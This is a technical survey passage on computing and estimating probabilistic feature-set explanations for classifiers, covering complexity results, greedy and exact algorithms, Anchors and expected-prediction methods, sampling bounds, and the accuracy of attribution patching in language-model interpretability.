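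One response is to accept locally minimal sets. Izza and colleagues find them in polynomial time for decision trees and for several kinds of logical classifier that make counting easy. For naive Bayes classifiers, which add up one score per feature for each class, their algorithm takes pseudo-polynomial time, meaning polynomial in the values of the numbers involved but not in their number of digits. A locally minimal set still guarantees the required precision. No single feature can be removed from it without losing that guarantee, but a group of features might be removable. In their experiments, locally minimal sets were subset-minimal most of the time, so the ten-feature classifier is probably not typical.

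For some classifiers, greedy deletion always ends at a subset-minimal set. Arenas and colleagues prove this for classifiers where changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a yes into a no. For these classifiers, greedy deletion also runs in polynomial time if counting is easy. The bank that approves every small loan but requires a steady job and a home for a large one is an example, if its features record a small loan, a steady job and a home.

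The search may need several passes, though. Suppose δ is 0.75 and the applicant has a job and a home and wants a large loan. A program that starts with all three features cannot drop the job or the home, because dropping either leaves a precision of 0.5. It can drop the loan size, because the job and the home are sufficient together. On a second pass, it can then drop the job, because the home alone has a precision of exactly 0.75. For exact sufficient reasons, one pass is enough, because a feature that the program cannot drop at first cannot be dropped later either.

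### Exact search when the model or the explanation is small

Exact methods can still work on some trees despite the worst-case hardness. If the explanation is very short, brute force works. A tree with 100 features has 161,700 sets of three features, and a program can quickly compute the precision of each. But the number of sets rises steeply with their size, and Arenas and colleagues note that their proofs imply W[2]-hardness in the size of the explanation, which presumably rules out a fixed-parameter algorithm.

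They also encode the search for a minimum-size set as a logical formula for a SAT solver. The number of completions that reach a leaf is always zero or a power of two, so the formula can represent the total by adding binary numbers. They report that solvers handle practical instances in tests on synthetic data and images of handwritten digits. The search is also easy if each subtree shares few features with the rest of the tree. A program can then work upwards from the leaves and store, for each subtree, the best precision for every number of fixed features and every choice of which shared features to fix.

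In *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models*, Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider (2026) show that finding a minimum-size δ-relevant set for a decision tree is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of yes leaves or the number of no leaves, whichever is smaller. Suppose a tree has thousands of yes leaves but only five no leaves. On the path to each no leaf, a feature must be 1, must be 0, or does not appear, so across the five paths there are at most $3^5 = 243$ patterns, however many features the tree tests. Features with the same pattern and the same value in the input are interchangeable, so the algorithm only has to determine how many of each kind to fix.

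For decision lists and decision sets, both collections of if-then rules, the parameter is the number of rules. The guarantee is the strongest available, since the precision is exact and no smaller set is δ-relevant. The running time can grow exponentially with the parameter, so the method suits compact models rather than large ensembles or neural networks.

### Fixing the size instead of the precision

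In another approach, the user chooses a size $k$ and the program looks for the most precise set of that size. If the features are uniform and independent, all sets of $k$ features have the same number of completions, so the most precise set is the one with the fewest exceptions. An exception is an input that agrees with the original on the set but gets a different prediction.

The number of exceptions is much easier to work with than the precision. Fixing another feature can only remove exceptions, and it removes fewer when other features have already removed some. This second property makes the function supermodular, and greedy algorithms for minimising supermodular functions have known guarantees. These algorithms can either add features to the empty set or delete them from the full set. The quality of the result depends on the function's curvature, which measures how much the effect of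 one feature shrinks as others are added. In tests on decision trees, these greedy algorithms were an efficient alternative to exact constraint optimisation.

Programs that add features greedily can miss a good explanation. Suppose a classifier answers yes if features 1 and 2 are equal or if features 3, 4 and 5 are all 1, and the input is all ones. Features 1 and 2 together have precision 1. Fixing just one of them leaves the precision at 0.5625, the same as with no features fixed, while fixing feature 3 raises it to 0.625. A greedy program that selects two features therefore picks two of the last three, which have precision 0.75. The user gets a short explanation with a known precision, but no guarantee that the precision is high or that no other pair is better.

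### A tolerance on δ for linear models

In a linear model, choosing the features is easy and counting is hard, whereas the reverse holds for a decision tree. If the features are again uniform and independent, the best set of size $k$ consists of the $k$ features that contribute most towards the prediction, as with exact sufficient reasons. It is therefore enough to find the smallest $k$ for which this set's precision reaches δ. Sampling can estimate each precision well enough to tell whether it reaches δ, except when it is almost exactly δ.

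A small tolerance ε removes this obstacle. The program may then return a set that is minimum-size for some threshold within ε of δ, rather than for δ itself. For instance, it can pick the threshold at random from that range, so that the threshold is unlikely to fall so close to one of the precisions that sampling gets the comparison wrong. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) regard Subercaseaux and colleagues' efficient algorithm for this relaxed problem as the main positive result to date on small probabilistic explanations.

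Because of the tolerance, the returned set is as short as possible for a threshold near the user's. The minimum size can change greatly with even a tiny change in δ, so this set may be much longer or shorter than the best set for the threshold they asked for. The method also does not transfer to circuits. A gap in precision removes the counting from that problem too, but choosing the features remains as hard as before.

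### Reading an explanation off a surrogate

A simpler model that imitates the classifier can supply the explanation. Koriche and colleagues describe an algorithm by Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) that takes this approach and needs only the classifier's outputs. It relies on a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on most inputs. To explain an input, it returns the features that the tree tests along that input's path.

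If the tree disagrees with the classifier on a share η of all inputs, these sets have an average precision of at least 1 − 2η. Every completion of such a set reaches the same leaf as the input, so the classifier can predict differently for the completion and the input only if it disagrees with the tree on at least one of them. Averaged over all inputs, this happens with probability at most 2η. With η = 0.005, the average precision is at least 0.99, and at most a tenth of inputs can have a precision below 0.9.

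The tree may be far too large to write down, but the algorithm only has to compute the path that the input takes. Its running time and the length of its explanations depend on the average size of the smallest sufficient reasons across all inputs. If a classifier usually has short exact explanations, the algorithm therefore finds short approximate ones quickly. However, the guarantee is for a random input and may not hold for a particular applicant.

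Koriche and colleagues use a sparse linear function as the surrogate, and their guarantee applies to each input separately. Their explanation gives non-zero weights to at most $k$ features, and the weighted sum of those features equals the model's output on the input, so it also works for models that predict a number. If a model sets an applicant's loan rate at 8%, the explanation might be that low debt subtracts 3 percentage points and a short credit history adds 11. A feature set could include these two facts but would not show that the first lowers the rate and the second raises it.

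An input $z$ meets the condition defined by the weights if its weighted sum equals that of the explained input $x$. This condition replaces agreement on a set of features, and it can admit inputs that differ from $x$ on the listed features if the differences cancel out in the sum. The relevance error is the expected squared difference, suitably scaled, between the model's outputs on $x$ and on a random input that meets the condition. For a yes/no classifier, it is the probability of a different prediction. Minimising this error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, so replacing feature sets with linear conditions does not remove the original difficulty.

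What Koriche and colleagues minimise instead is the fidelity error, the average squared difference between the weighted sum and the model's output, scaled in the same way. This average has no condition attached, so it is easy to estimate from samples. They draw the samples from a distribution in which each feature independently keeps its value from $x$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$. The parameter σ controls how closely the samples cluster around $x$, and σ = 0 gives the uniform distribution. They prove that

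$$\text{relevance error}\ \le\ (1+e^{-\sigma})^k\times\text{fidelity error}.$$

The factor is the reciprocal of $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$, the probability that a random input agrees with $x$ on all $k$ weighted features. On such inputs the weighted sum equals the model's output on $x$, so any difference between the model's outputs on the random input and on $x$ counts towards the fidelity error. By the same reasoning, when the $k$ features are taken as an ordinary feature set for a classifier, their precision is at least 1 minus the right-hand side. If $k$ = 5 and the fidelity error is 0.04, then at σ = 3, where about 5% of features change in each sample, the factor is 1.28 and the precision is at least 0.94. Under the uniform distribution the factor is 32, which makes the lower bound on precision negative, so it gives no guarantee.

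Koriche and colleagues give two algorithms. The first uses mixed integer programming, a general technique for optimisation with whole-number choices, to find the best weights for the sampled inputs. The second, iterative hard thresholding, repeatedly improves the weights and keeps only the $k$ most useful. It runs in polynomial time but has a weaker guarantee, and it needs many more samples as σ grows. In their experiments, the relevance errors of the two rarely differed by more than a few hundredths. The exact method proved its answers optimal within seconds on small and medium problems but not on the largest, while thresholding was by far the fastest method at every problem size.

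Both algorithms had lower relevance errors than LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs near the input. LIME sometimes had the lower fidelity error, which Koriche and colleagues attribute to its weighted sum not having to match the model on the input being explained. Their own guarantee depends on a good linear fit. If no $k$ features give a good fit, the program returns its best result with a bound too weak to be useful, and no choice of δ in advance can prevent this.

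### Averaging over all inputs

Bassan and colleagues make the greedy algorithm work again by explaining the classifier as a whole. Their global explanation is a set of features whose precision, averaged over all inputs, is at least δ. Adding a feature to the set never lowers this average, so greedily deleting one feature at a time yields a subset-minimal set.

On a dataset, adding a feature to the chosen set can raise the average precision but never lower it. The chosen features divide the rows into groups that share the same values of those features. If a share $p$ of a group gets the answer yes, two random rows from the group get the same answer with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. The average precision is the mean of these probabilities, weighted by group size. Adding a feature splits the groups, and a split cannot lower the mean because $p^2+(1-p)^2$ is a convex function of $p$.

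The method is fast because a program runs the classifier only once on each row and then regroups the rows for each candidate set. Bassan and colleagues can therefore compute subset-minimal global explanations in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. For decision trees, they need no dataset if the features are independent. Finding a subset-minimal explanation of a single prediction remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even when a dataset supplies the distribution.

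Minimum-size sets are also much easier to approximate for global explanations than for single predictions. If the features are independent, adding them greedily produces a global explanation for a fixed dataset whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. For a single prediction, Bassan and colleagues prove that no bounded approximation exists unless P = NP, even when the dataset has only one row. "Bounded" presumably means a factor that does not grow with the number of features, since returning all $n$ features is within a factor of $n$ of any non-empty optimum.

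The global explanation can be unstable. Some classifiers have almost as many subset-minimal global sets as sets of features, and the one a program finds can depend on how it breaks ties. Average precision measured on a dataset can also be misleading. A customer number that differs in every row puts each row in its own group, so its average precision is 1 even if the classifier ignores it. A few dozen ordinary yes/no features can have the same effect, because together they may distinguish every row from the others.

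An averaged explanation can also be wrong about the person who asked for it. For the approved applicant who wants a large loan from the bank that readily approves small ones, greedy deletion at δ = 0.8 returns loan size alone, even though the size of her loan counted against her. Her job and home together guarantee her approval, but their average precision is only 0.625, so they would fail the global test.

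A higher threshold does not guarantee a precise explanation for the exceptions. Suppose a classifier approves 97.4% of all inputs and refuses the rest. The average precision of the empty set is then about 0.95, so at δ = 0.9 the global explanation contains no features. For the refused inputs, the precision of that explanation is 0.026.

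## Estimating sufficiency by averages and by sampling

A program can quickly compute the exact precision of a feature set for decision trees and a few other models, but not for most classifiers in use. Two well-known methods avoid this computation. Wang and colleagues use the classifier's average score over completions instead of the share of completions that keep the prediction, because the average is easier to compute for some models. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) still uses precision but estimates it from random samples, so it works with any classifier that a program can query.

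### Averaging scores instead of counting decisions

Many classifiers compute a score before they decide. Let $f(z)$ be the score between 0 and 1 for an input $z$, and suppose the classifier answers yes when the score is at least a threshold $T$, usually 0.5. For an input $x$ that gets a yes, Wang and colleagues define two quantities for a feature set $S$:

$$\mathrm{SDP}(S)=\Pr_z\left[f(z)\ge T\mid z_S=x_S\right],\qquad \mathrm{EP}(S)=\mathbb{E}_z\left[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S\right].$$

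The same-decision probability (SDP) is the precision of $S$ when completions follow the distribution of the data. The expected prediction (EP) is the average score over random completions. If four equally likely completions score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the SDP is 0.75 and the EP is 0.65.

Computing the same-decision probability is NP-hard even when both the classifier and the distribution are naive Bayes models. The difficulty comes from the threshold. If the score is a weighted sum of independent features, its average is the weighted sum of the features' averages, which takes one pass to compute. But finding how often the score reaches $T$ requires counting the combinations of feature values that bring it there, and this counting problem is #P-complete for perceptrons.

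Averages can also be hard to compute. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability by passing it through an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid. *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (Khosravi, Choi and colleagues, 2019) notes that computing the expected prediction of logistic regression is NP-hard when the features follow an arbitrary naive Bayes distribution. Whether the average is tractable therefore depends on the combination of classifier and distribution.

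Most of the tractable pairs use a probabilistic circuit for the distribution. This is a network of sums and products in which each product combines distributions over separate groups of features and each sum mixes alternatives. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) contrasts these circuits with most other probabilistic models, whose designers aim for expressiveness and accept that exact inference is intractable. A circuit gives exact probabilities for any subset of the features in time polynomial in its size. Wang and colleagues list four tractable pairs:

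- Logistic regression with a naive Bayes model that makes the same predictions on complete inputs. The expected prediction is then the naive Bayes model's own class probability given the fixed features.
- A decision tree with a probabilistic circuit. The program multiplies each leaf's score by the probability that a completion reaches it, and adds up the results.
- A classifier that is itself a kind of circuit, with a probabilistic circuit of matching structure.
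- A single probabilistic circuit that models the features and the class together.

Khosravi and colleagues proved the result for matching circuits, which split the features into the same groups. A program can then break the average into averages over pairs of corresponding parts, in time proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes. If the circuits split the features differently, the problem is #P-hard. The result also requires the classifier to output a plain sum. With a sigmoid on top, as in most classification, their method can only approximate the average.

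The sigmoid matters for Wang and colleagues' experiments because they explain forests, which add up the outputs of several decision trees to get the log-odds of a yes, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$. The expected log-odds are exact, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But applying the sigmoid to them only approximates the expected probability. If half the completions have log-odds of 4 and the other half −2, the average is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. The true average probability is 0.55.

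### What a high average guarantees

A high average score limits how often the decision can change. Let $U$ be an upper bound on the score of any completion of $S$. Completions that get a no score less than $T$, and those that get a yes score at most $U$. The average is therefore at most $(1-\mathrm{SDP})\,T+\mathrm{SDP}\cdot U$, and rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{SDP}(S)\ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{EP}(S)-T}{U-T}.$$

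The inequality is strict unless every completion scores exactly $U$. With $T=0.5$ and $U=1$, an expected prediction of 0.9 guarantees a same-decision probability of at least 0.8, but an expected prediction of 0.6 guarantees only 0.2. Some classifiers come arbitrarily close to this second bound. For example, if a fifth of the completions score 1 and the rest score just under 0.5, the average is almost 0.6, and the classifier changes its decision on four fifths of them. But if every completion scores 0.6, the average is also 0.6 and the decision never changes. To guarantee a precision of 0.95 from the average alone, a set needs an expected prediction of 0.975.

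A smaller $U$ makes the bound stronger. For example, if all the features of an input that scores 0.57 are fixed, the only completion is the input itself, so the precision is 1. The bound is only 0.14 with $U=1$, but it is 1 with the true maximum, $U=0.57$. For a forest, Wang and colleagues compute $U$ by adding up the highest leaf value in each tree that is compatible with the fixed features. This sum is often higher than the true maximum, because leaves in different trees may require conflicting values of the free features.

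Another reason Wang and colleagues prefer the expected prediction is that it takes the classifier's confidence into account. The same-decision probability treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike, whereas a doctor wants to know how likely a patient is to have cancer. But a single average mixes how confident the classifier is with how often it predicts the positive class. Suppose all completions of one set score 0.6, while 70% of the completions of another score 1 and the rest score 0.1. A search for the highest average would pick the second set, which averages 0.73 against 0.6, although its precision is 0.7 and the first set's is 1.

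### Choosing the features

In the method of Wang and colleagues, the user sets a size limit $k$ and the program looks for

$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{S}\ \mathrm{EP}(S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |S|\le k.$$

If several sets tie, the program chooses the one whose feature values are most probable together, which Wang and colleagues call the most likely sufficient explanation. A subset is always at least as probable as a set that contains it, so this rule also removes features that leave the average unchanged. It does not remove features that raise the average only negligibly. On the Adult census data, explanations contained 2.99 features on average with a limit of three and 3.96 with a limit of four, so the user's limit determines the size almost entirely, and a smaller set might have been precise enough.

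Trying every set of up to $k$ features is too slow, so the program uses beam search. It evaluates the average for each feature alone and keeps the $b$ best. It then extends each of those by every unused feature, keeps the $b$ best sets, and repeats this up to size $k$. With $n$ features this takes at most about $nkb$ evaluations of the average. For an image of 784 pixels with $k=30$ and $b=5$, that is fewer than 118,000, and the program can run the evaluations for each size in parallel. It also records the best set found at each size, so a user can see what each extra feature adds. Like greedy addition, though, beam search can miss features that are useful only together, so it may not find the highest average.

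### Comparison with Anchors and exact explanations

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two forests of six trees each. One distinguished handwritten 3s from 5s, and the other used the Adult data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They learned a probabilistic circuit for each dataset. For each explanation of an image, they estimated precision from 10,000 random completions drawn from the circuit.

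| Data | Explanation | Average number of features | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Anchors, target 0.95 | – | 0.66 |
| Digits | Highest average, same size as Anchors | – | 0.86 |
| Digits | Highest average, limit of 10 | up to 10 | 0.99 |
| Adult | Minimum-size sufficient reason | 4.30 | 1 |
| Adult | Anchors | 2.02 | 0.98 |
| Adult | Highest average, size limit matched to Anchors | 2.17 | 0.97 |
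| Adult | Highest average, limit of 2 | 2.00 | 0.95 |

The new method does much better than Anchors on images but no better on census data. The image comparison is also biased towards the new method, because its search uses the same learned distribution that is used to measure the final precision, while Anchors uses its own perturbations. The results are therefore weak evidence that averaging scores helps, since a search that counted decisions under the learned distribution might have done just as well.

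### When the learned distribution is wrong

The precisions in the table are for completions drawn from the learned circuit, which may differ from real data. Wang and colleagues assume that the learned distribution is accurate. If it isn't, the expected prediction is wrong and the lower bound applies to the wrong distribution. Drawing more samples from the circuit reduces sampling error but doesn't correct these errors.

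A small error in the learned distribution can cause a large error in an explanation's estimated precision. Suppose 1% of a bank's applicants match the features in an explanation, and the bank refuses half of them. A learned distribution that leaves out those refused applicants is wrong about 0.5% of all applicants, but the explanation's estimated precision is 1 when its true precision is 0.5.

This risk grows with the size of the explanation, because fewer real inputs match it. On the Adult data, a typical two-feature explanation has a probability of about 2%, so a user can check it against the many matching rows. For the digits, the average log-probability of the 30-pixel explanations is −11.8, or about 8 in a million if the logarithms are natural. The training data contain only about 12,000 images of 3s and 5s, so probably none matches a typical explanation. The reported precision therefore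 depends on how well the circuit generalises.

### How Anchors searches

Anchors needs no access to the inside of the classifier and no learned model of the data. It makes completions by perturbing the input, in a way that depends on the type of data:

- In text, it replaces the free words with random words of the same part of speech, with similar words more likely.
- In a table, it keeps the fixed features and copies all the others from another row. This preserves correlations among the free features but not between the free and the fixed ones, so it can combine "husband" with the rest of an unmarried woman's record.
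- In an image, it keeps the chosen patches and puts another picture over the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues call the resulting images quite unrealistic.

The search starts with the empty set and adds one feature at a time. At each step, the program must find the most precise of many candidate sets without drawing thousands of samples for clearly poor ones. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate set corresponds to a machine, and each play draws one random completion and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

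The bandit algorithm, KL-LUCB, maintains a confidence interval for the precision of every candidate. It repeatedly draws samples for two candidates: the one with the highest estimated precision and, among the others, the one with the highest upper limit. It stops when the second candidate's upper limit is at most 0.1 above the first's lower limit. The chosen candidate's precision is then within 0.1 of the best available, with a probability of at least 95%. The user can change both the 0.1 tolerance and the 95% confidence level, which are defaults.

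Anchors also uses beam search, keeping ten candidates, because a program that keeps only one cannot undo a bad choice. If a candidate's interval includes the target precision, usually 0.95, the program draws more samples until the whole interval lies above or below the target. Among the sets that meet the target, it returns the one with the greatest coverage, the share of perturbed inputs that the set applies to. Adding a feature cannot increase coverage, so the program can safely discard any candidate that covers less than the best valid set.

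When a particular set passes the test, its true precision under the perturbations is at least 0.95, except with a small probability of error. Anchors gives no such guarantee about the set's size. Koriche and colleagues point out that the precision target is trivial to meet, since the set of all features has a precision of 1, and that the beam search for a short set has no approximation guarantee. The result may be neither minimum-size nor subset-minimal, and more samples would not fix this, because the search never examines most of the possible sets.

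A long explanation can therefore result from a poor search or from a prediction that depends on many features, and a user cannot tell which from the length alone. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of the second case from the Adult data, in which the classifier assigns a probability of only 0.57 to its prediction. Almost any change to the input reverses the decision, and the anchor has nine conditions.

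### How many samples are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works for any classifier. If a program draws $m$ independent completions of a set, the share that keep the prediction differs from the true precision by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. For 95% confidence this probability has to be at most 0.05, which requires

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

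For $\varepsilon=0.02$, this gives about 4,600 samples. The required number of samples doesn't depend on the number of features, as in the version of the problem with a gap in precision. Halving the error requires four times as many samples. The 10,000 samples that Wang and colleagues drew for each explanation put its estimated precision within 0.014 of the circuit's true value, at the same confidence.

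This calculation is valid for one set that the user chose before drawing the samples. Suppose instead that a program tests 10,000 candidate sets and reports the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest is likely to be too high. For example, suppose every candidate has a true precision of 0.9 and the program draws 100 samples for each. The chance that a given set keeps the prediction in at least 99 of its samples is about 0.03%, so about three of the 10,000 sets will do so on average. The program then reports a precision of 0.99 or more for a set that is no better than the others.

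The remedy is to make all the estimates accurate at once. If each one has a failure probability of at most 0.05/10,000, the probability that any of them fails is at most 0.05, whether or not the estimates are independent. The sample size becomes

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2\times 10{,}000/0.05)}{2\times 0.02^2}\ \approx\ 16{,}100.$$

The highest estimate is then also within 0.02 of the true precision of its set. Each set needs only 3.5 times as many samples, because the number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But the program must run the classifier 161 million times in total.

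It takes less computation to choose a set using rough estimates and then draw 4,600 fresh samples to check that set alone. The guarantee for a single set applies because the fresh samples had no influence on the choice. If the set fails and the program tests another, the second set counts as another candidate, and the sample size has to increase accordingly.

Unless the program draws new samples for each test, the adjustment must also include sets that the program might have tested if the samples had come out differently. There are about 79 million sets of up to five features out of 100, and covering them all requires about 27,300 samples per set for the same error of 0.02. For their linear explanations, whose weights can take infinitely many values, Koriche and colleagues give a worst-case figure of 2.9 million samples with five features out of 100 and an error of 0.1, but they found that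 far fewer were enough in practice.

Anchors needs fewer samples than these figures for two reasons. First, it estimates the precision of poor candidates only roughly. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 60 samples are enough to estimate a single precision to within 0.175, which is half the distance between 0.6 and 0.95. Second, its intervals are narrower than Hoeffding's when the precision is close to 1. If 95% of the samples keep the prediction, the lower limit of such an interval can reach 0.93 after about 1,100 samples, compared with 4,600 for Hoeffding's. The bandit guarantee covers all the candidates in a round, but the published algorithm uses the same 5% failure probability in every round, so the total can reach 25% over five rounds.

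### How precise anchors are in practice

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three tabular datasets with three classifiers each. Average precision on held-out real data was between 93.4% and 99.7%, against a target of 95%. They also asked 26 students to predict what a classifier would do on new inputs. After seeing one anchor, the students were right in 93% to 100% of the cases where they felt confident enough to answer, depending on the task. After one explanation from LIME, which fits a linear model near the input, the range was 58% to 98%. Students answered less often with anchors because they could see when an anchor did not apply.

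Anchors does much worse when its precision is measured under a different distribution from the one it sampled. In 2022, Izza and colleagues ran it with a target precision of 0.95 on decision trees, for which they could compute the precision exactly, and assumed that all inputs were equally likely. When Anchors sampled from the training data, its average precision was 76.8% on Adult and 32.9% on a dermatology dataset. When it sampled uniformly, the figures rose to 93.7% and 87.2%, so much of the shortfall on these datasets comes from this mismatch.

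The mismatch does not fully explain the low precision. On a dataset of spam emails, uniform sampling raised the precision only from 63.3% to 65.3%, and the average anchor grew from 6.3 features to 28. On the same tree, Izza and colleagues' own method found sets averaging 3.8 features with a precision of 96.5%. They note that the Anchors software can generate samples from outside the distribution it is given, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

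Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, applied a stricter test, using a logic solver to check whether any completion of an anchor gets a different prediction. Such a completion existed for more than 99% of the inputs on two of their five datasets, and for more than 80% on two others. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defends this test on the grounds that Ribeiro and colleagues describe an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features do not matter. However, the formal definition that Ribeiro and colleagues give requires only high precision, and a precision of 0.95 allows exceptions. The test therefore shows that anchors are rarely sufficient reasons, but it does not show that they lack the required precision.

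The exceptions can still be ordinary inputs. In an example from Ignatiev and colleagues, a classifier labels a pit viper a reptile, and the explanation from Anchors is that the animal has no hair, gives no milk, has no teeth according to the dataset, and has no fins. A toad in the same dataset has all four properties, but the classifier labels it an amphibian. An exact sufficient reason for the viper's label is that the animal has no feathers, gives no milk, and has a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. This excludes the toad, which has four legs and no tail.

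## Replacing an intervention with a gradient

Activation patching is the counterpart of varying a free feature, applied to components inside a network. It replaces a component's activation with the one from another input, and each component needs its own run of the network. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a text of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), since each neuron has a separate activation at each token.

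Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once by treating the network as linear near the original input. Nanda proposed it in *Attribution Patching* as a quick way to find components worth testing with actual patching. Some researchers now define circuits by its scores. For example, *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) defines a model's arithmetic circuit as the 1% of units with the highest scores.

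### The first-order estimate

Let $a$ be a component's activation on the input under study, $a'$ its activation on the other input, and $\delta=a'-a$ the change that the patch makes. Let $M(a)$ be a number that summarises the network's output, as a function of this one activation. In language models, $M$ is often the difference between two logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens. For the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", researchers use the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The other input is the same text with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave".

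Activation patching measures the true effect $\Delta=M(a+\delta)-M(a)$. Taylor's theorem expands the first term as

$$M(a+\delta)=M(a)+\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta+\text{terms of second and higher order in }\delta.$$

Dropping the higher-order terms leaves the attribution patching estimate, $\hat\Delta=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$. If the activation is a single number, this is the slope of $M$ times the change in activation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a neuron gets a high score only if it responds differently to the two inputs and the output is sensitive to that difference.

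The estimate is exact when the output is linear in the activation. In the small bank network from the first section, replacing neuron J's activation of 1 with 0 lowers the output unit's sum by 1. The estimate is also −1, because the slope is 1 and the activation changes by −1. But the bank's decision is a step function of that sum. For the applicant with four yeses, the sum is 2, where the step function's slope is zero, so the estimated effect of every patch on the decision is zero.

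Attribution patching therefore needs a score instead of a decision, and even some smooth scores don't work. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) gives the example of KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. KL divergence is never negative and is zero before any patch, so it is at its minimum for the unpatched network. Its gradient there is zero, and so is the estimated effect of patching each component.

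### The cost

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes the gradient with respect to every activation in one backward pass. Attribution patching needs that pass and two forward passes, one on each input, to record the activations. It then computes each component's score by multiplying numbers from these passes.

Nanda assumes that a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, however many components there are. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token text takes 120,000 forward passes, or about 30,000 times as much computation. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could patch whole layers first and split up only the important ones.

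The saving is even more useful for edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. Components in a language model add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, from which later components read. Patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes only what $v$ receives from $u$, while every other component still receives $u$'s original output. Because $v$'s input is a sum, the estimated effect is

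$$(a'_u-a_u)\cdot\nabla_{\text{input of }v}M.$$

The same three passes supply both factors for every edge. Syed and colleagues average the absolute value of this score over many pairs of inputs, so that positive and negative effects on different pairs don't cancel, and keep the $k$ edges with the highest averages as the circuit. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds. Activation patching would have taken more than three million forward passes.

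### Saturation

Suppose the output is the logistic function of an activation, $M(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$, and a patch changes the activation from 6 to −6. The output falls from 0.998 to 0.002, so the true effect is −0.995. The slope of the logistic function is $M(a)(1-M(a))$, which is only 0.0025 at $a=6$. Multiplying this slope by the change of −12 gives an estimate of −0.030, so a component that controls the output almost completely gets a score near zero.

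The function is saturated at 6, meaning that it is nearly flat there. The size and direction of the error depend on where the patch starts and how far it goes:

| Patch | True effect | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to −6 | −0.995 | −0.030 |
| 6 to 0 | −0.498 | −0.015 |
| 0 to 6 | 0.498 | 1.5 |
| −0.85 to 0.85 | 0.401 | 0.357 |

The second and third rows use the same two activations in opposite directions, and one estimate is far too small while the other is three times too large. Researchers patch in both directions. Nanda mostly inserts activations from the normal text into a run on the altered text, while Kramár and colleagues do the reverse.

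Overestimates do less harm than underestimates, because a researcher can patch the highest-scoring components properly and discard any whose true effect is small. But the researcher would miss an important component with a low score unless they patched every component, which the method is meant to avoid. Both Nanda and Kramár et al. therefore worry mainly about these false negatives.

Attention heads are especially prone to saturation. A head scores each position in the text by multiplying a "query" vector from the current position by that position's "key" vector, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, that position's weight is a logistic function of its score, shifted by a constant. A head with 99.8% of its weight on one token is therefore saturated, as in the example above.

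Kramár and colleagues measured the true effects of the attention components in the language model Pythia-12B and compared them with the estimates. The model had to name the country for the city Barcelona, and the patches came from the same text with Beijing instead. Many keys and queries with large true effects had low estimates. Patching them often changed the attention weights considerably, which suggests that saturation caused the low estimates.

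Normalisation causes a similar error. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the network rescales it to a standard length. In two dimensions, rescaling to length 1 turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). Making the vector slightly longer or shorter does not change this result, so the gradient in that direction is zero. A patch that replaces (3, 4) with (−3, −4) moves the vector along the same direction, so its estimated effect is zero even though it reverses the layer's input. Nanda blames normalisation for much of the method's poor performance when a patch replaces the whole residual stream. A single head's output is usually a small part of the stream and points in a different direction, so normalisation matters less when a patch replaces only that output.

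### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later components do. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

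Kramár and colleagues examined three neurons with badly underestimated effects. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so indirect effects must have cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so its low score must have another explanation, such as cancellation between indirect paths. This kind of error depends heavily on the pair of inputs, and averaging over many pairs reduces it.

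### Good circuits from poor estimates

Syed and colleagues tested edge scores from attribution patching on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand. They compared the method with ACDC, an automated search that removes edges one by one and tests each removal with activation patching. Attribution patching recovered the known circuits better on two of the tasks and on average, although it only approximates the measurement that ACDC makes.

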